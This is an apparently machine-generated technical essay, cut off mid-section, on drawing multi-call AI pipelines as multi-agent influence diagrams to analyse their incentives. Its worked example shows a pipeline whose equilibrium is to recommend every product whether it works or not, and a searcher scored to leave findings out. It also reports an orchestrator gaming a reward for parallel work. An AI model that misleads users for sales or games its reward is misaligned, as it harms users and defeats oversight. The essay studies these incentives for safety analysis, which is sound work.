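# Modeling multi-call AI pipelines as multi-agent influence diagrams

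## What is a multi-agent influence diagram, and how is an AI pipeline drawn as one?

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is a graph of a situation in which several agents make decisions. Each node stands for an uncertain fact, a choice or a payoff. The arrows show what each agent can observe when it chooses and what its choice affects. One can use the diagram to work out what each agent would do to get the highest payoff, given what the others do.

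An AI pipeline answers a request using several model calls, tools and an orchestrator, which is the code or model that decides which calls and tools run and what each receives. In Microsoft's Magentic-One, for example, an orchestrator directs specialized agents named WebSurfer, FileSurfer and Coder (*DiLLS*, 2026). The user sees a single system giving one answer, but each call has its own inputs and often its own training signal. A MAID can represent the pipeline as one agent or as several, and the two diagrams sometimes lead to different conclusions.

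### Where the formalism comes from

A multi-agent influence diagram extends the single-agent influence diagram, which Howard and Matheson described in 1984 as a tool for decision analysis. An influence diagram adds choices and payoffs to a Bayesian network, which is a graph without cycles in which every variable has a probability distribution that depends only on its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended the idea to several agents, and the journal version with the same title, Koller and Milch (2003), became the standard reference.

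Koller and Milch wanted to make games easier to compute. Games are usually drawn as trees with a branch for every possible sequence of moves, and such trees grow exponentially. Their test case was a road with plots of land along it, where each owner decides what to build after seeing only the plots immediately to the north. With four plots and three types of building, the tree has 6,561 end points, and a standard solver would need a table of about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries. The diagram grows only in proportion to the number of plots, and they used its structure to solve the game for a road with 34 owners in about an hour and 21 minutes.

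The arrows in a MAID need not represent causation. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, gave them a causal interpretation and called the result a causal game. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, found that practical applications of causal game theory remain limited. Anyone who draws a commercial pipeline as a causal game is therefore relying more on theorems than on a record of successful predictions.

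### The product-advice pipeline

Suppose a user asks a pipeline whether to buy a product that works with probability 0.6. The orchestrator calls a searcher, which is a model call with a search tool. The tool reveals whether the product works, and the searcher then writes a note. It can report the finding ("works" or "fails") or leave it out, which makes the note shorter. A second model call, the writer, sees only the note and either recommends the product or warns against it. The user reads this answer and decides whether to buy. The user gets +1 for buying a working product, −1 for buying a failing one, and 0 for not buying. The pipeline gets 1 if the user buys and 0 otherwise.

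A MAID of this story has three kinds of node:

- **Chance nodes**, drawn as circles, are facts that no agent chooses. Here there is one, X, for whether the product works.
- **Decision nodes**, drawn as squares, are choices. There are three: the note N, the recommendation or warning R, and the purchase B.
- **Utility nodes**, drawn as diamonds, are payoffs, and each belongs to a named agent. The user's depends on X and B, the pipeline's on B alone.

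An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node's value depends on the node the arrow comes from, while an arrow into a decision node, called an information edge, means that the agent observes the value of the node it comes from before choosing. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) draws information edges as dotted lines to distinguish them from the other arrows. The pipeline's three information edges are X to N, N to R, and R to B.

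The missing arrows matter as much as the ones drawn. No arrow runs from X to R or from X to B, so neither the writer nor the user sees the search result itself. There is also no arrow from X to the pipeline's utility, because the pipeline gets the same utility from a purchase whether or not the product works, and everything that goes wrong in this example starts from that.

In this pipeline, the orchestrator has no node because it is fixed code that always calls the searcher and then passes the note along. An orchestrator that would act differently if the payoffs changed would need its own decision node.

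### Rules, payoffs and equilibrium

The diagram leaves open how the agents behave. A decision rule fills that gap for one decision node: for each thing the agent might observe there, it gives a probability for each action. An agent's policy is the collection of its decision rules, and a policy profile contains one policy for every agent. Once a profile is in place no choices remain open, and the diagram turns into an ordinary Bayesian network with the joint distribution

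$$\Pr{}^{\pi}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{d},\mathbf{u})=\prod_{V\in\mathbf{V}\setminus\mathbf{D}}\Pr(v\mid\mathbf{pa}_V)\;\cdot\;\prod_{D\in\mathbf{D}}\pi_D(d\mid\mathbf{pa}_D)$$

The first product runs over the chance and utility nodes, whose distributions come with the model. The second runs over the decision nodes, whose distributions the agents choose. In both, **pa** stands for the values of a node's parents. For the product-advice pipeline the formula comes down to four factors, since each payoff follows with certainty from its parents:

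$$\Pr(x)\cdot\pi_N(n\mid x)\cdot\pi_R(r\mid n)\cdot\pi_B(b\mid r)$$

An agent's expected utility is its average payoff under this distribution. Under honest reporting, the searcher reports what the tool showed, the writer recommends the product exactly when the note reads "works", and the user buys exactly when the answer is a recommendation. The product works with probability 0.6, and the user then buys it and gains 1. Otherwise the writer warns against it and the user doesn't buy, for a payoff of 0. The expected number of purchases and the user's expected payoff are therefore both 0.6.

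If the writer instead recommends the product every time and the user still follows recommendations, purchases rise to 1.0 and the user's payoff falls to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2.

Buying would still be the best response for a user who understood this. A recommendation that is always given carries no information, so the user is left with the original probability of 0.6. At that probability, buying is worth 0.2 on average and not buying is worth 0. Always recommending leaves the user 0.4 worse off on average than honest reports would.

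Buying on a recommendation is here the user's best response: a policy that maximizes an agent's expected utility while all other policies stay fixed. A profile in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others is a Nash equilibrium. In symbols, writing π⁻ⁱ for the policies of everyone except agent i,

$$EU^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\;\ge\;EU^i(\sigma^i,\pi^{-i})\quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative policy } \sigma^i$$

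If we treat the whole pipeline as one agent for now, honest reporting is not an equilibrium. When the user follows recommendations, the pipeline can raise its payoff from 0.6 to 1.0 by recommending everything. It is an equilibrium for the pipeline to recommend every time and for the user to buy whenever the pipeline recommends.

No other equilibrium is better for the user, because in every equilibrium the user always buys and gets a payoff of 0.2. The probability that the product works averages 0.6 over the answers the pipeline gives, so after at least one of those answers it is 0.6 or higher, and the user buys. The pipeline earns 1 per purchase and could give that answer every time, so in any equilibrium it must already be getting a purchase every time.

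Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* that a MAID may have no equilibrium of this kind when an agent forgets what it saw or did earlier.

### One agent or separate players

There are two natural ways to assign the pipeline's decision nodes to agents.

In the first drawing, N and R both belong to a single merged agent, which has one utility node with an arrow from B. The user is the only other agent. The information edges are unchanged, so the merged agent sees the search result when it chooses the note but sees only the note when it chooses the recommendation. This is unusual for a single agent, because it may lose information between its two decisions.

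The second drawing keeps the nodes N, R and B and the edges between them, but the searcher and the writer are now separate players, each with its own utility node. Unlike the first drawing, it must specify how each player is scored. Two scorings cover the cases of most interest.

- **JOINT** gives the searcher and the writer 1 each for a purchase. Both utility nodes have an arrow from B.
- **SPLIT** gives the searcher 1 for the short note that omits the finding and 0 for either longer note, and gives the writer 1 for a purchase. The searcher's utility node now has its arrow from N, and what the user does makes no difference to it.

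Developers use both patterns. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) covers systems in which all modules share one global reward, as in JOINT. It also covers OPERA, which trains three parts on different rewards. OPERA rewards the planner for breaking the question up validly, the answering part for reasoning and factual correctness, and the rewriter for formatting and the relevance of what it retrieves.

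Many real pipelines probably fall between JOINT and SPLIT. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a question-answering pipeline with a query rewriter, a document retriever, a selector that filters the documents, and a generator that writes the answer. The rewriter, selector and generator share a reward, the F1 score of the final answer (a measure of its overlap with the correct one). Each also has its own penalty. The rewriter loses 0.5 for producing more than four sub-questions, the selector loses 1 for duplicate or badly formatted document numbers, and the generator loses 0.5 for an answer that runs too long. The scoring is therefore mostly JOINT with a small SPLIT part, some of which is a preference for brevity, as in the example here.

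Chen and colleagues kept the system's retriever fixed and treated it as part of the environment, which is also how the search tool enters the product-advice diagram. The three trained modules run on the same language model with the same weights, but the training method treats them as three agents, so the number of agents to draw need not equal the number of neural networks.

### Which rules depend on which

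A MAID shows what each agent observes, but it does not show how one agent's choice of decision rule depends on another's. Hammond and colleagues show this dependence in a mechanized graph, which adds a parent to every node in the diagram. The added parent represents the decision rule behind a decision node, or the probability distribution behind a chance or utility node. Arrows connect these added nodes. An arrow into a decision rule means that the agent choosing the rule may need to take the node at the other end into account. Unlike the arrows in the original diagram, these arrows can form a cycle, which happens when the best rule for A depends on B's rule and the best rule for B depends on A's.

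The underlying idea is Koller and Milch's notion of strategic relevance. One decision rule is relevant to another if changing the first, with everything else fixed, can make an optimal choice of the second suboptimal. In their example, Alice is thinking of poisoning her neighbor Bob's tree because it blocks her view of the ocean. Whether the poison would work depends on whether Bob calls a tree doctor when the tree looks sick, so Bob's rule is relevant to hers. Her rule isn't relevant to his, because he can see whether the tree is sick, and how it got sick then makes no difference to its chances of survival.

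One can read relevance off the graph without any numbers. To test whether rule A matters to the choice of rule B:

1. Add an imaginary extra parent to decision A, standing for its rule.
2. Hold fixed everything that the agent at B observes, together with the action it takes there.
3. Check whether a path remains open from the extra parent to a payoff that belongs to B's agent and lies downstream of B.

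Fixing a node closes any path that runs through it, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head there. In that case, fixing the node, or anything downstream of it, opens the path, because two possible causes of an observed result carry information about each other. If no path is open, A is irrelevant whatever the probabilities and payoffs. An open path means that A matters for some probabilities and payoffs, though perhaps not the actual ones.

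The exception matters for the user, because someone who sees a move may still need to know the rule behind it. Koller and Milch illustrate this with a card game in which one player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees only the bet. The second player has to know the first player's betting rule to infer anything about the card from the bet. Similarly, the user has to know the pipeline's rule for recommending products. A recommendation is strong evidence that a product works if the pipeline recommends only working products, but it is no evidence if the pipeline recommends everything.

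Applied to the separate players, the test gives this:

| Whose rule is being chosen | Other rules that matter under JOINT | Other rules that matter under SPLIT |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher | writer's and user's | none |
| Writer | user's | user's |
| User | searcher's and writer's | searcher's and writer's |

The writer's row shows that the searcher's rule has no bearing on what the writer should do, even though the writer reads the searcher's note. This is because there is no arrow from X to the pipeline's payoff. A writer that earns 1 per purchase gains nothing from learning whether the product works, so it doesn't need to know what the note means. The change of scoring shows up in the searcher's row, because under SPLIT the searcher would write the same short note whatever the writer and the user did with it.

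Hammond and colleagues also define a looser kind of relevance, for agents whose rules need to be optimal only in situations that actually arise. Under this definition, the searcher's rule is relevant to the writer's because it determines which notes the writer receives.

### Interventions before and after the rules are set

A causal game is a MAID whose arrows are causal. This means that whatever decision rules the agents adopt, the resulting network must correctly predict the effects of an outside intervention on a variable. A post-policy intervention happens after the agents have chosen their rules, which they keep using. In the mechanized graph, it acts on an ordinary node. A pre-policy intervention happens before the agents choose their rules, and they know about it, so they can adapt. It acts on one of the added nodes, and its effects spread along the arrows to the agents' rules.

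The two can differ widely in this pipeline. Suppose the pipeline is in the equilibrium where it always recommends, and the manufacturer cuts corners, so that the product works with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6. If nobody finds out until the rules are set, the user keeps buying, so purchases stay at 1.0 and the user's expected payoff drops to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If everyone knows beforehand, purchases fall to zero. If any answer still led to a sale, the pipeline would always give that answer, so it would carry no information and the user's expected payoff from buying would be −0.2.

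The same logic applies to the example that Hammond and colleagues use throughout their paper. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring system observes whether the worker has a degree, but not whether they are hard-working. If a lottery decides who attends instead, and the firm knows this when it sets its hiring rule, a degree no longer indicates that a worker is hard-working, so the best rule is to hire everyone.

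### Two questions about the two drawings

A standard design in reinforcement learning, the actor-critic system, suggests that the choice between drawing the searcher and the writer as one agent or two is more than a matter of taste. In an actor-critic system, the critic learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. If they are drawn as two agents, the actor's payoff is the critic's prediction, and the critic's payoff is its accuracy. Neither payoff is the reward itself, even though the system as a whole clearly behaves as if it were pursuing the reward.

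*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves that, in a one-step version, a drawing with a single reward-maximizing agent is a valid abstraction of the two-player drawing. An abstraction here is a simpler causal model that gives the same predictions as the detailed one under every intervention that can be translated between them. Either drawing therefore works for predicting behavior, but the choice matters for analyzing incentives. In the two-player drawing, a standard graphical test devised for single-agent diagrams finds no incentive for the actor or the critic to manipulate the state of the environment. The one-agent drawing accounts for the incentive the system intuitively has to do so.

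The product-advice pipeline raises the same two questions. When can one merge the searcher and the writer into a single agent with a single utility and still predict correctly what the pipeline will do? When the drawings are not interchangeable in this way, how do they differ in what they imply about what the system has an incentive to influence and whether it deceives anyone?

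## Which parts of a pipeline make decisions at all?

A modeler can merge the searcher and the writer into a single agent only if both make decisions, which the diagrams so far have assumed. A real pipeline contains code that only passes text along, model calls that nobody trained for the task, and model calls that developers trained on the pipeline's results. Drawing all of these as decision nodes will wrongly attribute incentives to parts such as a search index, but drawing none of them that way will omit incentives that training has created.

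*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. In the paper's examples, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

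In the product-advice pipeline, suppose that users follow the answers they get and that the writer recommends the product every time. The developer reverses the payoff, so that the pipeline earns 1 when the user does not buy, and retrains the writer. If the new writer warns against the product every time, its rule depends on the effects of its answers, and R is a decision. If the writer keeps recommending the product regardless of the payoff and of what users do, R is a chance node, even though its recommendations increase sales.

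### From experiments to a diagram

Kenton and colleagues turned this test into two algorithms. Both use the mechanized graph, which adds a node for the rule or distribution that generates each variable. The modeler does not need to know in advance which variables are decisions or utilities, but must be able to intervene on every variable and every added node.

The first algorithm finds the arrows. To learn whether W affects V, the modeler fixes everything else, changes W alone and looks for a change in V. An arrow runs from W to V if, for some setting **y** of all the other variables, two values of W give different results:

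$$P(V\mid do(\mathbf{Y}=\mathbf{y},W=w))\;\neq\;P(V\mid do(\mathbf{Y}=\mathbf{y},W=w'))$$

Here "do" means the modeler imposes the value. The variables include the added nodes, so the same procedure shows which rules respond to changes in which other rules. Changing a rule is a pre-policy intervention, so the other parts must have time to adapt. For a trained model, this means changing the setup and finishing training before measuring anything.

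The modeler should try many settings of the other parts. Under the JOINT scoring, the searcher and the writer each earn 1 for a purchase. If the writer recommends everything, the note has no effect on sales, so changing the searcher's payoff for a sale doesn't change the searcher's rule, and N looks like a chance node. If the modeler instead fixes the writer's rule to recommend only when the note reads "works", a searcher that earns 1 for a purchase will report that a product works, and a searcher that earns 1 for no purchase will leave the finding out. One such pair of results establishes an arrow, but the modeler has to go through every setting to rule an arrow out.

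An arrow into a rule does not yet show whether the agent values the thing it responds to or merely makes use of it. The first algorithm therefore labels some of the arrows between added nodes as terminal. The arrow from W's added node to V's is terminal if it passes two checks:

- V's rule still responds after the modeler has cut W off from everything W affects. W then matters for its own sake.
- V's rule stops responding once the modeler has cut V off from everything V affects. The response was then about what V brings about.

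The modeler cuts off a variable by making all of its children ignore their own parents, and makes this change early enough for the agents to take it into account.

The arrow from the payoff to the writer's rule passes both checks. Nothing lies downstream of the payoff, so there is nothing to cut and the writer's response to the payoff remains. If the user ignores the answer, the writer can no longer affect the payoff, and the response disappears. The writer's rule also responds to the user's rule. If users buy whatever the pipeline warns them against, a writer that earns 1 per purchase will switch to warnings. The arrow from the user's rule is not terminal, because purchases are only a means to the payoff and the response disappears when the payoff no longer depends on them.

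The second algorithm uses only the terminal arrows. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its added node, and a utility if a terminal arrow runs out of its added node. All other variables are chance nodes. The algorithm gives the same color to decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows, and each color stands for one agent.

Under SPLIT, where the searcher earns 1 for a short note and the writer earns 1 for a purchase, the algorithm identifies three agents, namely the searcher, the writer and the user. It also identifies three under JOINT if the searcher and the writer have separate payoff nodes that the modeler can change one at a time. If the training code instead computes a single reward for both, their decision rules respond to the same node and the algorithm gives N and R the same color. The same happens in the assistance game, where a human and a robot share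 a utility.

### What has to be true for the result to be right

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the true diagram under five assumptions:

- Every connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to exactly one agent and contains at least one of each. A shared reward node violates this. So does an agent whose action has no path to its own payoff.
- Agents choose optimally in every situation, whatever the modeler has changed. This implies that they know about the change.
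- Agents break ties in a fixed order, so that no rule changes without a reason.
- Only the added nodes of decisions have terminal arrows running into them.
- The modeler can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

A pipeline of language models will not satisfy all of these assumptions exactly. Optimal choice in every situation is probably the least realistic. If every note in training reports the finding, the writer never trains on short notes, so its response to one comes from earlier training. The assumption about interventions is also hard to meet. A developer can rewrite a reward or reprogram a simulated user, but can't make real customers buy what they have been warned against. In practice, one would run the test in simulation or as a thought experiment. Kenton and colleagues work through their own examples by reasoning alone.

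Weaker conditions are enough if the modeler only wants to avoid missing a decision. The algorithms will find a decision if the diagram includes the agent's utility or a variable between the decision and that utility, if the included variable matters enough to shape the agent's behavior, and if the modeler can change it in ways that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to. However, the algorithms may also label some chance nodes as decisions.

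### The parts of the product-advice pipeline

The table shows what happens to each kind of part when the developer reverses the payoff and retrains whatever the pipeline normally trains.

| Part | Response to the reversed payoff | Type of node |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool | returns the same results | chance |
| Fixed routing code | makes the same calls in the same order | chance, or no node at all |
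| Frozen model call that gets no news of the change | same output probabilities for the same input | chance |
| Model call trained with the pipeline | retraining yields a different rule | decision |
| Orchestrator model trained on the pipeline's payoff | retraining changes which calls it makes | decision |

The routing code alone fails the test for being an agent, but the code together with the developer who maintains it passes. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, a thermostat. If someone rebuilds the heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat works as before, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

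Frozen models fail to qualify as agents for the same reason. After training, a policy is a fixed function from inputs to action probabilities. A change in the world may alter the inputs but not the function. The training process would have produced a different function if the reward or the environment had been different. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy. They consider this an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

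The square for R therefore stands for the writer together with its training. Suppose a developer trains the writer on sales, freezes it and deploys it. A modeler who wants to predict what sales-based training will produce should draw R as a decision node. If the question is how the deployed pipeline will behave after the manufacturer ships a bad batch, R should be a chance node, because the frozen writer will keep recommending the product.

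A model that the developer rents from another company and never trains is a chance node in both cases. Its provider trained it on other rewards, which may have given it habits that resemble the effects of SPLIT scoring, such as writing short notes. The developer cannot change those habits by changing the pipeline's payoff.

### Frozen models that adapt to what they read

Language models make this harder, because a frozen model can behave differently after reading something new. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans would usually adapt if suitably informed that their actions had new consequences, and they note that it is easy to inform a human in words. A developer can inform a language model the same way. Suppose the writer's instructions are to maximize sales, and the developer adds a sentence saying that users now buy whatever the pipeline warns them against. The writer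 may well start issuing warnings, although its weights have not changed.

Whether it then passes the test depends on where the sentence belongs in the diagram. R has one parent, the note. The instructions have no node of their own, so they are part of the rule that turns notes into answers, and that rule has changed. In this diagram the frozen writer adapts, so R is a decision. The modeler could instead give the instructions a node with an arrow into R. The rule then takes both the instructions and the note as input. The rule stays the same and only its input changes, so R is a chance node.

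The drawing without the extra node is better if the pipeline gives the writer current information about the effects of its answers, for instance because an orchestrator adds sales figures to the writer's instructions. The writer will then respond to changes in those effects much as a trained part would, but without retraining. In the product-advice pipeline, the writer receives only a note, so it gets no information about changes in users' habits.

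This argument relies on an analogy with humans, so it needs to be tested by an experiment on language models. The experiment would have to distinguish adaptation from obedience. Almost any model will issue warnings if instructed to, which is not evidence of agency, so the added sentence should describe only consequences. With contrary users, a writer that pursues sales would warn against every product, a writer that pursues the user's payoff would warn against exactly the products that work, and a writer that aims only for true answers would not change its behavior. The developer could also add that nobody will read the answer. Any change in behavior that was due to consequences should then disappear, as the definition of a terminal arrow requires.

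### An orchestrator trained with frozen subagents

In the pipeline of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, only the orchestrator learns. It splits a task into subtasks, creates a subagent for each and runs them in parallel. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes this pipeline as the most openly documented industrial case of trained orchestration among the systems it covers, with up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps.

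According to the Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, training updates only the orchestrator. The subagents are fixed checkpoints of earlier models, and the training objective leaves out what they do. The team's reason is that a reward for the final answer is a poor guide to any single subagent's work: a correct answer may hide a subagent's mistake, and a wrong one does not mean that all of them failed. The orchestrator's reward is

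$$r=\lambda_1\,r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\,r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because otherwise it tends to settle into doing everything itself. The middle term rewards subtasks that the subagents complete, to keep the orchestrator from collecting the first reward by creating many subagents without meaningfully dividing the work. The last term scores the solution to the whole task. During training, the team reduces the weights λ on the first two terms to zero, so that only the score for the task is left.

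The orchestrator passes the adaptation test. When it games the reward for parallel work, it is responding to a payoff, and a different reward would have trained a different orchestrator. The subagents fail the test because their weights stay the same whatever the reward. Each subagent's output is therefore a chance node, with arrows from the subtask it receives and the material it finds. The Kimi Team similarly describes these outputs as "environmental observations rather than differentiable decision points".

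A chance node can still strongly affect the agent that observes it. The team trained the orchestrator with small subagents first and then with larger ones, which amounts to changing the distributions behind the chance nodes and letting the orchestrator adapt. In the mechanized graph, arrows run from those distributions to the orchestrator's decision rule, and none run back. A subagent may behave differently when the orchestrator words a subtask differently, but the arrow from the subtask already represents that effect.

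In searches that cover many sources, the trained system achieved an F1 score of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. Although the pipeline has subagents, it contains only one decision-maker, so there are no separate decision-makers to merge.

Some developers do the reverse. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes s3, a system that trains the part that searches and freezes the model that writes the answer. The search part is rewarded for how well the frozen model answers with the documents it receives. On medical questions, s3 reached 76.6% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for Search-R1, which trains one model end to end. If the product-advice pipeline worked like s3, N would be its only decision and R would be a chance node.

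### Measuring how goal-directed a part is

The adaptation test gives a yes-or-no answer and requires interventions that may be impractical. One can instead measure how much a part's observed behavior looks like the pursuit of a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines such a measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that one may ascribe goals to a system if doing so helps predict its behavior.

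For a given utility, the method first works out which levels of expected utility are attainable. For each level it takes the most random policy that attains it, so as to assume nothing about the system beyond its level of success. Of these policies it picks the one that best predicts the observed policy π. The score is the margin, in average log probability, by which that prediction beats a uniform guess:

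$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{*}}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log\pi^{*}(D\mid\mathbf{Pa}_D)-\log\tfrac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\Big)\Big]$$

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it with probability 0.8. The best prediction of its move has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, which is the maximum for a choice between two actions.

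One can do the same for the writer. Assume that the searcher always reports its finding and that users follow the answers.

| Frozen writer's policy | MEG for sales | MEG for the user's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends everything | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Recommends only products that work | 0.02 | 0.69 |

The honest writer scores 0.02 because the content of the note makes no difference to sales. A prediction based on sales can do no better than "recommends with probability 0.6, whatever the note", which barely beats a coin flip. MEG thus identifies the payoff that each writer serves. It gives a frozen writer the highest possible score even though that writer fails the adaptation test, because MEG only measures how well present behavior fits a goal, while the test concerns what the writer would do if the world changed.

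The fit also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. When they widened the goal from one square to four, an optimal policy's score for the environment's reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9. Success is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies would succeed. If users bought the product whatever answer they got, every writer would score zero for sales.

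Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score on this measure for the goal of producing exactly the outputs it produces, so measuring the writer's goal-directedness toward its own text would be pointless. The score also describes behavior only in situations the data cover, and two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that good behavior becomes a weaker sign of good goals as systems grow more capable, because helpfulness may serve some other objective.

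For language models the more direct evidence comes from Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They wanted to separate unwillingness from inability, so they compared what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

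A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The tasks involved stacking three, four or five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with an error of about 10%. The model could measure as often as it liked. Everitt and colleagues also tested each step separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block, and then simulated how a model with those abilities would do on the whole task. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks.

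Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured a block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement did not bring the models to full goal-directedness.

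These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may well do better. The result still matters for modeling a pipeline, because a diagram solved for best responses assumes that every decision-maker fully uses its abilities. Everitt and colleagues also measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short, which can work against the task. The searcher under SPLIT has this conflict, because its prompt may ask for a full report while its training rewards a short note.

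### Does the answer depend on who draws the diagram?

Kenton and colleagues themselves point out that the result of the adaptation test depends on which variables the modeler includes. They describe three people who model a thermometer. The first includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its reading is correct. In this model, the blueprint is a decision, the thermometer is a chance node and the correctness of the reading is a utility. The second person leaves out the blueprint, and the thermometer becomes the decision. The third leaves out correctness, and the thermometer becomes the utility that guided the designer's choice of blueprint.

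The same can happen with a pipeline. Suppose a developer under JOINT has logs of the search results, notes and answers, but not of purchases. The searcher's rule responds to how the writer uses the notes, and without purchases in the diagram, nothing lies downstream of the answer. The algorithms therefore classify the answer as a utility instead of the writer's decision, and the searcher seems to optimize for the answer itself.

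Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is true of agency in general. Calling something an agent requires deciding where its boundary lies, whether it is the source of its actions, which goals count as meaningful and which changes in behavior count as adaptation. They think each of these depends on an arbitrary choice. Their argument about adaptation fits the frozen writer well, since a policy can be said to adapt whenever a new input leads to a new output, or never to adapt because the same input always leads to the same action.

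MacDermott and colleagues object to a related feature of the adaptation test. The modeler has to label some variables as mechanisms, but Kenton and colleagues do not define the term. A modeler can describe the same mouse and cheese with or without these labels, and the algorithms find an agent only in the description that has them.

The test is still useful, because once the modeler has fixed the variables and the way of intervening on them, whether the writer's rule changes with the payoff is a matter of fact. The thermometer models with and without the blueprint are also consistent with each other, because the node behind the thermometer represents something different in each. In the model with all three variables, it represents how the thermometer depends on the blueprint. When the blueprint is left out, it represents the thermometer's overall distribution. Abel and colleagues give reasons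 to think that almost any system allows several plausible frames, but they don't show that there is never a good reason to prefer one. They leave open how to choose, and mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion.

The purpose of the analysis settles much of the question of which parts of a pipeline make decisions. Kenton and colleagues advise modelers to include the variables they care about, whether as ways to influence the system or as ends in themselves, and to use only variables they know how to measure and change. If the concern is that the pipeline sells people products that fail, the diagram has to include purchases and payoffs, so logs that don't record purchases are not enough. The modeler should also state whether "adapting" includes retraining or only changes at run time. Otherwise one person may draw R as a square and another as a circle without either being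 wrong.

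## When does a single-agent model predict what the separate parts will do?

When the searcher and the writer both make decisions, a modeler has to ask whether a single decision-maker can represent them both. In a 2026 paper on collective agency, Jørgensen and colleagues give the most direct formal answer so far. On their account, a group counts as a single agent if a model with one rational decision-maker is a valid abstraction of the detailed causal game, meaning it predicts correctly both with and without interventions. The members need no leader or common plan. They also need not think about one another, which many philosophical accounts of group agency require.

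### Where the idea comes from

Doctors once regarded total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but studies that raised it through diet contradicted each other. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) use this episode in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* to show how a simplified causal model can go wrong. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which harms the heart, and HDL, which protects it. A diet can raise the total by raising either one, with opposite effects on heart disease, so a model that contains only the total can't predict which effect a diet will have.

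Their condition for a sound simplification compares two ways of predicting what an intervention in the detailed model will do, in the simple model's terms. The first is to work out the effects in the detailed model and then translate the outcome. The second is to translate the intervention and then work out its effects in the simple model. If both give the same probabilities for every allowed intervention, the simple model is an exact transformation of the detailed one. Every intervention in the simple model must also correspond to at least one in the detailed model, so that it stands for something a person could do.

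In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) argued that this condition is too weak. In one of their examples, the first model has a variable X₂ that copies X₁, while in the second model the two variables are independent. If the only allowed intervention in the first model sets X₁, and the only one in the second sets both variables to the same value, then each model is a transformation of the other, even though X₁ affects X₂ only in the first. This can happen because the modeler is free to choose which interventions correspond. Beckers and Halpern removed that freedom by making the translation of outcomes determine the translation of interventions.

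In another example, a campaign can show two advertisements to 99 voters, who fall into three groups of 33. Voters in the same group respond to the advertisements in the same way. A simple model that keeps only each group's vote total and the winner correctly predicts the effect of the advertisements. It can't represent changing one particular person's vote, so the modeler has to leave that intervention out.

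### Translating the pipeline into one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues extend this idea to games by allowing interventions on the added nodes of the mechanized graph, which hold the agents' rules and the distributions of all other variables. In the product-advice pipeline, the candidate simple model is a merged agent that sees the search result X and gives an answer. A note can carry the whole search result, so an agent that writes the note for its own use loses no information. For simplicity, suppose users buy exactly what the pipeline recommends unless an intervention changes this.

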